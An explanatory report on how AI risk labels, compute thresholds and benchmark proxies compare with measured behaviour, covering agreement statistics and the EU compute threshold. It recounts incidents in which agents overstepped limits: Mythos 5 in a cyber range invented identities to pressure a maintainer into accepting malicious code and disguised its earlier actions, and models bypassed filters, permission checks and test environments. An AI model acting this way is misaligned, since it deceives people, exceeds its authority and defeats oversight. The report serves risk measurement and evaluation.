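# How well proxy risk labels agree with measured behaviour of AI systems

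## Risk labels, proxy scores and behavioural measurements

Developers, regulators and researchers sort AI systems by how dangerous they are. The harms that worry them most are rare or have not happened yet, so they rely mainly on indirect evidence: the computing power used to train a system, its expected use, expert rankings, standard test scores and the system's self-reports. Fewer studies record what systems do in laboratory trials, simulated attacks and ordinary use. The two kinds of evidence do not always agree, and the choice between them can affect security measures, release decisions and legal duties, which often depend on a system's risk category.

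One example of such a disagreement involves Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one large language model. The AI company Anthropic published their *System Card* (2026) on 9 June 2026. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Anthropic rated the "alignment risk" from its models as very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier system. By alignment risk it meant the risk of significantly harmful outcomes caused largely by a model acting against its developer's intentions.

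Seven weeks later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had been running a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent works through a security challenge on its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but it invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code.

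The nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 overstepped are hard to weigh against the "very low" rating because the test conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately opened internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, and given no instruction against social engineering. Faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent events. AISI found no resulting harm, and it does not know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere or how far the agent believed its situation was fictional.

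In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the June card, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. The June card had also warned that Mythos 5 would occasionally take reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, which fairly described the trouble that followed.

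### Four kinds of evidence

A *risk label* is a category that someone assigns to a system to say how dangerous it is. Examples include "very low", "high-risk" in legislation, and OpenAI's cyber risk levels. Some labels cover a single danger. For instance, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at its level CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and judged that it fell short of CB-2, which concerns new ones.

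A *proxy score* is a number that people use in place of the risk itself. Anthropic computes one by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests with fixed tasks and scoring) into a single index of general ability. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, with a 95% interval from 157.32 to 165.39. Points on this index don't correspond to any amount of harm. Anthropic watches the trend in the scores, and Mythos 5 was about as far above the earlier trend line as Mythos Preview had been. The company took this as evidence against a compounding acceleration in which AI systems speed up their own development.

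A *self-report* is a model's answer to a question about itself. In interviews about its circumstances, Mythos 5 came across as settled and content. It also repeatedly asked the interviewers to check its statements against evidence of its internal states, which is good advice for self-reports in general.

A *behavioural measurement* is a record of what a system did under stated conditions, counted by a stated rule. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 50 crash categories from Firefox 147, with some of the browser's defences removed, and allowed five attempts at each. An attempt earned full marks only if the model built a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 did this in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Someone who doubts that figure can dispute the conditions or the scoring rule, whereas a risk label such as "very low" gives them much less to dispute.

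### From computing power to harm

These kinds of evidence differ in how directly they relate to harm. The least direct is evidence about inputs, chiefly *compute*, the amount of calculation used in training. More compute generally produces more *capability*, meaning what a system can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Capability can lead to harm in two ways. A person may use the system to do damage, in which case the risk depends on *uplift*, how much better people do the task with the system than without it. Or the system may do something harmful that nobody made it do, in which case the risk depends on *propensity*, how often that happens. In both cases, the outcome also depends on who has access, which safeguards are running and how well the targets defend themselves.

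*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends modelling this whole path, from a model's characteristics through hazardous situations to harm. Most practice stops much earlier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) observes that compute has become the common first filter for deciding which models need closer oversight (the EU's AI Act contains a compute threshold), and that capability often serves as an imperfect proxy for risk.

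Some information is lost at each step. Developers can forecast a model's general ability from its compute, data and design before training starts, but Caputo and colleagues note that the forecast is less dependable for models specialised in fields such as biology and for models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better test set-up may reveal abilities the testers missed.

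In one of Anthropic's own tests, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved an average speed-up of 50.67 times, while its successor, Opus 4.8, averaged 32.64. Run records show that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The average therefore reflects how long each model tended to keep going as well as what it could do.

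Safeguards can also make a risk label disagree with measured behaviour. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same trained model, but Fable 5, the public version, runs with classifiers that detect dangerous requests and hand them to a weaker model. In a test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 Fable 5 episodes. Without them, Mythos 5 gained full control of code execution on more than half of the 41 targets. Someone rating the model and someone rating the product can therefore correctly assign opposite labels.

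### Three kinds of mismatch

A label and a measurement may disagree because the label is wrong, because the measurement is wrong, or because they concern different questions.

It is hard to prove that a risk label is wrong, and reviewers more often find that the evidence for it is insufficient. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed that part of the report along with non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. The risk may still have been very low. To show otherwise, METR would have needed evidence that the models could do, or did, something that the label excludes.

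Measurements also go wrong for more mundane reasons, such as incomplete searches and inconsistent hardware. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during cyber tests. The models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside party's test environment (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic had counted the incidents by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and a scan of these found a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier runs of the training speed-up test used machines with different processors, so the scores varied with the hardware. When Anthropic repeated the test on one type of processor, Mythos Preview's score rose from 42.42 to 60.81,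 while Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed.

In the remaining kind of mismatch, both findings are sound but concern different risks. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company also monitored its staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses), the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, or launched subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. This rate measures how often the model oversteps when users want ordinary work done, whereas the CB-1 judgement concerns what a malicious user could get from the model if it simply complied. Reducing the rate to zero would therefore not remove the model's weapons knowledge.

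Differences in units can create the same illusion. The ratio between nine runs in 43 and one completion in 10,000 is not informative, even though the first rate looks much worse. A run in AISI's test consisted of many steps, and one bad step was enough to mark the whole run. The models and settings also differed.

The Mythos 5 case falls mostly under this last heading. Anthropic's label covered significant harm from its models, taking its monitoring and security into account, whereas AISI recorded actions in a set-up that lacked some of those protections, and found no harm. But the label rested partly on internal monitoring that had found no long-running strategic deception, and partly on the judgement that the model was unlikely to have harmful propensities. A sustained effort to fool a software maintainer with invented identities is evidence against that judgement, at least in unusual conditions,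 and Anthropic's revision in September suggests that the company agreed.

### Why people use labels at all

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic assessed the model's alignment risk largely by comparing it with Fable 5, which already had a "very low" rating. The company judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. Anthropic had in turn carried over the rating of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its April assessment of Mythos Preview. Each comparison saved work and was reasonable on its own, but a mistake in the first rating carries over to the later ones. AISI detected its incident only four days after the Opus 5 card appeared.

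Labels are also available before there is anything to test. This is useful because a developer has to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft from the first day of training. Caputo and colleagues therefore propose a preliminary tier based on forecasts, which the developer revises as test results come in.

Risk labels are stable enough to attach duties to, whereas a measured rate changes with the prompt, the tools and the model version. Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which precautions apply. Committing in advance is a large part of their purpose, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can always find reasons to set it a little higher.

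### Tests as proxies for harm

Behavioural measurements are closer to harm than a compute figure is, but they are still proxies, so they are not a definitive standard for checking risk labels. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and described a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's responses to a score. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% used the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure, and only 36 distinguished harms by severity. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that users suffer.

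Yu and colleagues give a worked example of how to turn a test result into an expected loss. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in one benchmark. To estimate the annual cost for a medium-sized platform, they multiplied this rate by four other quantities: the share of queries that attempt such an attack (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (about 3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,591). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year, which they rightly present as a rough illustration. Only one of the five factors came from the benchmark, and an error of the same proportion in any of the others would change the estimate just as much.

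So when a label and a test disagree, we need an *outside criterion*, a third result independent of both, to show which is the better guide, rather than assuming the test is right. The next section explains how to find one and gives the formulas for agreement.

### Labels set as a precaution

Developers sometimes apply a strict risk label because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Such a label describes the state of their evidence and does not mean that anyone has demonstrated a danger.

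This situation arises because many safety tests are designed to rule out a capability. Anthropic used to run a suite of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that it lacked the skills to speed up AI research meaningfully. Mythos 5 beat the thresholds on all but one, so the suite no longer provided that reassurance, though the results did not show that the model could replace a researcher. METR's tests of the same model, which Anthropic quotes in the June card, were similarly inconclusive. After 38 hard software tasks, METR could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic turned to other evidence, above all its staff's daily experience with Mythos 5, and judged that the model was still below its risk threshold. A more cautious developer could have assigned a higher risk label based on the same test results.

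The case for caution is that the loss from a danger can be much larger than the cost of a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs C and prevents a loss L if the danger is real, which has probability p. The safeguard is worth having when p × L > C, or p > C/L. If the loss is 100 times the cost, any probability above 1% is enough. At a probability of 5%, the strict label is therefore the right decision, even though the danger will be absent 19 times out of 20. Counting those 19 cases as labelling errors would penalise the developer for a sound policy. Because a precautionary label can be justified at such a low probability, it is weak evidence that the danger exists.

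Caputo and colleagues would account for this in the tiers with safety buffers, which move borderline systems into the higher tier. The buffers would be wider where measurement is less exact and where the potential harm is greater, and developers would need stronger evidence to shrink them at the upper tiers. Raman and colleagues also recommend margins of safety, and prefer setting good enough thresholds now to waiting for perfect ones.

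Developers do not always resolve doubt in that direction. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated targets instead of people. In the same document, it raised its alignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty. Both decisions are defensible, but both labels depended on how Anthropic chose to treat doubtful evidence as well as on the evidence itself.

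## How agreement is calculated and a disagreement settled

Suppose researchers run 100 AI systems through the same simulated attacks and find 10 of them dangerous. Two risk labels already exist for these systems. Label A marks 10 systems as high-risk, 5 of which were found dangerous. Label B marks none as high-risk.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, marked high-risk | 5 | 0 |
| Dangerous, not marked | 5 | 10 |
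| Harmless, marked high-risk | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless, not marked | 85 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 0% |
| Precision | 50% | undefined |
| κ | 0.44 | 0 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of systems on which the label and the measurement give the same verdict. Both labels reach 90%, because harmless systems are so common that a label can do well by calling everything harmless. *Sensitivity*, the share of dangerous systems that a label flags, exposes the difference. So does *precision*, the share of flagged systems that are dangerous, although Label B has no precision because it flags nothing. (F1, a common average of the two, needs a baseline of its own, since a label that flags everything can score well where danger is common.)

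Precision depends heavily on how common dangerous cases are in the sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a grader, here a model that checks other systems' output. It flags 32 of 40 defective outputs and wrongly flags 12 of 80 sound ones, so its precision on that test set is 32/44, or 73%. In ordinary use, perhaps 20 outputs in 1,000 are defective. With the same error rates, the grader would raise 16 correct flags and 147 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 10%. Evaluators still have good reason to fill a test with defects, because a random sample of 100 outputs would contain only about two, and missing one of them would move the estimated sensitivity by 50 percentage points. They have to reweight the results before applying them to ordinary use.

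The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the label and the measurement were unrelated but each kept its current share of "dangerous" classifications. Label A and the measurement each classify 10% of systems as dangerous, so p_e = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. Label B classifies no systems as dangerous, so p_e = 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, which equals the observed agreement, and κ = 0. If the measurement had also classified no systems as dangerous, agreement would be perfect, but κ would be 0/0, which is undefined.

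There is no good general answer to how high κ should be. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) notes that the best-known verbal scale for κ became a standard even though its inventors admitted that it was arbitrary. The paper suggests that values between about 0.40 and 0.75 represent fair to good agreement. Label A's κ falls in that range, but few regulators would call its agreement fair or good, because it misses half of the dangerous systems.

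### Why κ falls when danger is rare

If a label and a measurement each correctly classify 95% of dangerous systems and 95% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of systems, however common dangerous systems are. But by a formula derived in Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), κ is 0.81 when half of the systems are dangerous, 0.61 when a tenth are, and only 0.14 when one in a hundred is. κ falls even though the label and the measurement are as accurate as before, which statisticians call the κ paradox.

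When nearly every verdict is "harmless", p_e approaches 1 and leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so the same number of disagreements lowers κ more. Among 1,000 systems of which 10 are dangerous, the label would flag nine or ten correctly and about 50 by mistake. The measurement would do the same, but mostly with a different 50. κ is low because the two would seldom flag the same system.

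Gwet considers the fall in κ a defect and proposes AC1, which keeps the form of κ but replaces the chance term, p_e, with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the two raters flag. This term never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as danger becomes rare. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when someone guesses, that guesses behave like coin flips, and that a very uneven split between categories suggests little guessing. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for AC1 using the quality ratings that three evaluators gave to 57 medical trials.

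In one of Gwet's examples, two raters judge whether 125 people have a trait, and agree that 118 do. One rater finds the trait absent in two people and the other in five, with no overlap. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of κ, is −0.03. Gwet finds this value absurd. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94. But if the purpose was to find the few people without the trait, a value near zero seems about right, because the raters never picked the same person.

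Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is the *disagreement* expected between unrelated raters who flag equally often. As a result, AC1 can approach 1 even when two sets of verdicts are unrelated. In one of their examples, two raters each flag 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and κ is −0.11. The same problem affects the two risk labels above, where AC1 is slightly higher for Label B, which never finds anything, than for Label A (0.89 against 0.88).

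AC1 therefore removes the paradox but is nearly useless for judging whether a label can find rare dangers, so researchers do well to report both κ and AC1. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports both for two language models that decided whether safety or ethics was a central concern of a research paper. The models agreed on 85% of papers, with a κ of 0.46 and an AC1 of 0.79, and 77% of the papers fell into one class. A reader who also has the four counts, as in the table above, can calculate every other measure.

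The right statistic depends on how the ratings are collected. Caban (2026) says in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's κ suits only two fixed raters who both judge every item. Fleiss' κ allows the raters to change as long as each item gets the same number of ratings, and Krippendorff's α also allows missing ratings. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so that share does not describe the whole field.

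### Ordered labels, rankings and rates

Many risk labels have more than two levels, and confusing neighbouring levels is usually a smaller mistake than confusing distant ones. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for this with partial credit:

κ_w = (Σ w_ij p_ij − Σ w_ij e_ij) / (1 − Σ w_ij e_ij)

In this formula, p_ij is the share of systems labelled level i and measured at level j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the credit, from 0 to 1. A common choice for m ordered levels is w_ij = 1 − (i − j)²/(m − 1)². If the levels are low, high and critical, the credit is 0.75 when the label is off by one level and 0 when it is off by two. These weights treat underrating a critical system and overrating a low one by the same number of levels as equally bad. A regulator can choose unequal weights instead, but has to set them before collecting the data.

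Proxy scores such as training compute are not divided into risk levels, so researchers usually compare how the proxy and the measured behaviour rank the systems. For n systems with no ties, the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Suppose five models, listed from least to most compute, rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for misbehaviour. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Multiplying every model's misbehaviour rate by 100 would leave ρ unchanged, so a high ρ does not show that any system is safe enough, though it can help someone choose the safest of several.

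A correlation can also arise because two scores both depend on a third quantity, often general capability. Partial correlation removes the part that a straight-line relationship with this third quantity, z, explains:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If two safety benchmarks correlate at 0.60, and each correlates with capability at 0.70, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22, so capability accounts for most of their apparent agreement about safety.

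Two measures for scoring predicted rates are *directional accuracy*, the share of cases in which a forecaster correctly predicts whether a rate will rise or fall, and the *error factor*, the larger of predicted/actual and actual/predicted. Suppose an old model misbehaved in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, the developer predicts 1 in 10,000 for its successor, and the true figure is 3. The forecast has the wrong direction and an error factor of 3, whereas a baseline forecast of no change would have an error factor of 1.5. Directional accuracy also needs a baseline, because if four out of five rates fall anyway, a forecaster who always predicts a fall will be right 80% of the time, much as Label B was right about 90% of systems. When the observed rate is zero, the error factor is undefined, and the evaluator has to use the range of rates consistent with the data.

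### How noise hides agreement

A label and a measurement may track the same danger closely and still correlate weakly, because one or both of them are noisy. *A standard for test reliability in group research* sets out the relationship: the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true values, multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing by that square root gives Spearman's correction:

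r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose an expert ranking with reliability 0.80 correlates at 0.30 with a misbehaviour rate whose reliability is 0.60. The corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.43.

The correction can be very unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated results from tests of people's ability to suppress a habitual response. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Reliabilities are estimates too, and *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that accounts for their uncertainty. If the figures of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80 above had standard errors of 0.13, 0.08 and 0.05, which is plausible for about 50 systems, the corrected 0.43 would have a standard error of 0.19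 and a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.81. When only published summaries are available, the method assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, which rates of rare misbehaviour seldom do.

Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same weak grader helped produce both scores, its mistakes would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would inflate it further. Reliability also does not guarantee construct validity, because a test that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly reliable. Someone deciding today whether to release a system has only the noisy scores, so the relevant correlation is the observed 0.30, not the 0.43 that better measurement might achieve.

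Averaging repeated runs brings the observed correlation closer to that figure without a correction. If one run has reliability r, the average of k similar runs has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging four runs would raise reliability from 0.60 to 0.86, and the observed correlation in the example should rise from 0.30 to about 0.36. Repetition matters even more for rare behaviour. A system that misbehaves in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 runs, so one such result does not refute a "high-risk" label.

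### Finding the better guide

None of the measures so far shows which side is right. The table at the start treated the simulated attacks as the standard, but the attacks could have missed dangers that Label A picked up. Confirmed incidents or a trial with human participants could serve as an outside standard, although incident reports can't test a label if officials read them before assigning it. Jarmak describes an analysis of 1,750 runs by coding agents in which one model submitted finished work every time. A count of submissions would have shown perfect performance, but an external check found that the model had solved the problem in only 44% of its runs.

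Investigating every system takes a lot of work, so researchers may investigate only the disagreements. Label A and the measurement disagree about 10 systems. If investigation supported the measurement in seven cases and the label in three, that would be weak evidence for the measurement, because it would win seven or more cases 17% of the time if the two were equally good. Silva's human check provides stronger evidence. The reviewer favoured the main model over the second one in 29 of 34 disagreements, and the chance of a result at least that favourable would be about 1 in 50,000 if the models were equally good. However, the reviewer was one of the paper's authors and applied the same definitions as the models, so the check was not fully independent.

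Such a review also cannot find mistakes that the label and the measurement share. If four of the 85 systems rated harmless by both Label A and the measurement were dangerous, nobody would notice. Caban makes a similar point about AI graders: if they all score conversations with the same unrealistic simulated user, they agree only about a distorted input. The investigators should therefore also review a random sample of the agreed cases.

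Even when the measurement is the better guide, the label may be worth keeping if it adds something. To find out, researchers can compare systems with the same test result. Suppose that, among systems that passed the simulated attacks, 12% of those with a high-risk label later caused an incident, against 3% of the rest. The label then contains information that the test missed. If both figures were 5%, and the two groups also matched among systems that failed the test, the label would add nothing, however well it correlated with incidents overall. With finer-grained scores, a regression does the same job:

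log-odds of an incident = a + b × measurement + c × label

The test is whether c differs from zero and whether including the label improves predictions for systems not used to fit the equation. Noise in the measurement can also make a label seem to add information when it is only a second rough measurement of the same thing.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. In practice, researchers check that the treatment changes both and that the surrogate predicts the outcome. They also check a much stricter condition:

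P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a patient's blood pressure, also knowing which drug they took should not improve our estimate of their stroke risk.

An invented AI example shows why the last condition matters. The treatment is a new round of safety training, the surrogate is whether a model refuses a harmful request in words, and the outcome is whether it carries out the harmful action with its tools. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the old version refuses 500. It still takes the action after 2% of its refusals, and after 40% of the requests it accepts, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210 harmful actions. The new version refuses 900. If both rates stayed the same, it would take 18 + 40 = 58 harmful actions. But if the training mainly changed the model's wording, and it now acts after 12% of its refusals, the total is 108 + 40 = 148.

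Refusals rose from 50% in the first version to 90% in the second, while harmful actions fell by less than a third. Within each version, a refusal still predicts less harm, so the correlation between refusal and harm would not have revealed the problem. It appears only when we compare the rate of harm among refusals in the two versions, which was 2% in the first and 12% in the second.

Prentice's condition is hard to establish, because researchers can fail to find a remaining effect of the treatment but cannot prove that it is zero. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another, and a benchmark that has predicted the effect of one kind of training may fail for another kind. Above all, the test needs data on the real outcome. Developers can collect this for deleted files or leaked passwords, but not for catastrophes that have never occurred.

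### Forecasts, sources of error and altered tests

When real outcomes will appear after release, a developer can write down a forecast beforehand and score it later. The forecast should specify the predicted rate, the kind of conversations it covers and the rule for counting misbehaviour. One example is a frozen forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. As with risk tiers, committing in advance keeps the developer from adjusting the terms to suit the result. Jarmak does the same for graders, setting the required agreement, the threshold for κ and the minimum number of trials before the graders run. That procedure has so far worked only on replayed cases, so it illustrates a design but is not yet field evidence.

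If every forecast is about three times too low, multiplying future forecasts by three would largely fix them. If half are three times too low and half are three times too high, the average error factor is the same, but no single multiplier will help. On a logarithmic scale, the average signed error measures the correctable bias, and the spread around it measures the remaining noise.

Researchers can divide up the noise in a measurement in a similar way. Let V_s be the variance between systems, V_p the variance that arises because different prompts suit different systems, and V_r the variance between identical runs. For n_p prompts with n_r runs each,

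reliability = V_s / (V_s + V_p/n_p + V_r/(n_p × n_r))

If the variances are 4, 12 and 4, a test with 10 prompts and four runs of each has a reliability of 0.75. Doubling the runs of each prompt raises this only to 0.76, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to 0.86.

Caban follows an evaluation through task design, simulated users and grading, and multiplies the shares of valid signal that survive each stage. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would leave 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% of the signal. The calculation usefully shows how small faults accumulate, but Caban presents it as a heuristic and could not estimate the grading term for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined.

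Changing the test conditions can reveal a faulty measurement without any outside criterion. One way is to remove something that should be essential. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of an airline-booking benchmark's tasks, so a pass was poor evidence of skill. Another way is to change something that should be irrelevant. Jarmak recommends showing a grader the same two answers in both orders, or adding padding that doesn't change the substance, and counting how often the verdict changes. Caban reports another study in which replacing one simulated user with another changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points. For risk tests, an important change is to remove clues that a model is being tested. If misbehaviour then becomes more common, evaluation awareness was probably lowering the original rate.

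### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether scores reflect the trait they are supposed to measure or just the method used. Their *multitrait-multimethod matrix* requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Scores have convergent validity if different methods of measuring the same trait correlate well, and discriminant validity if those correlations are higher than the correlations between different traits, even traits measured by the same method.

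The invented matrix below covers two traits of AI models, deceptiveness and recklessness. The researchers measure each trait with a questionnaire the models answer about themselves and with simulated tasks. The diagonal shows the reliability of each measure, and the other cells show the correlations between measures.

| | Deceptive (questionnaire) | Reckless (questionnaire) | Deceptive (tasks) | Reckless (tasks) |
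|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (questionnaire) | 0.90 | | | |
| Reckless (questionnaire) | 0.70 | 0.88 | | |
| Deceptive (tasks) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.75 | |
| Reckless (tasks) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The questionnaire's scores are highly reliable, but its deceptiveness score correlates at 0.70 with its own recklessness score and at only 0.25 with deception in the tasks. Noise explains little of this low correlation, since Spearman's correction raises it only to 0.30. Most likely, the questionnaire mainly measures a general style of answering, such as a readiness to admit faults. The tasks have a milder form of the same weakness, because their two scores correlate with each other (0.35) slightly more than either does with the matching questionnaire score.

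The matrix alone does not show that the tasks are the better guide, because a poor questionnaire would correlate weakly even with a perfect test. Showing that requires an outside criterion, or a third method that shares few features with the other two. It also requires many systems. With 20 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.22 to 0.62, and few developers have 20 models that differ enough to be worth comparing.

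## Training-compute thresholds against measured capability

Training compute is by far the most common basis for numerical thresholds in AI policy, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The EU's AI Act contains a prominent example. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The model then carries the risk label "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. (The Act sorts AI applications separately, by intended use.)

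### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about 6ND operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts differs by about 6%.

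The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would pass the EU threshold in about 18 days. For 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which matters little when the largest and smallest models are many powers of ten apart.

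Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Act's recitals include activities meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their rule excludes computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, even though the recitals include it.

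AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows how much the rules for counting compute can matter. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Erben and colleagues would count the search, which makes the total about 540 times larger. The rules also matter for merged models. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ operations, adding them up gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10²⁵ and leaves the merged model just short of the presumption. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

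### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. Erben and colleagues note that this is hard to argue before training, when there is no model to test, although the developer can compare the planned design with existing models.

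The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and its reach, judged partly by whether it has 10,000 registered business users.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on a press report of an internal note, listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following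 months.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. His successor rescinded the order, but California's SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more compute than the EU threshold but less than the American one.

### Compute and capability

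Across a wide range of model sizes, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs clearly produced better next-token predictions. Over the past decade, training compute has grown by a factor of about 100 million, and language models have become far more capable. But compute correlates only weakly with scores averaged over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

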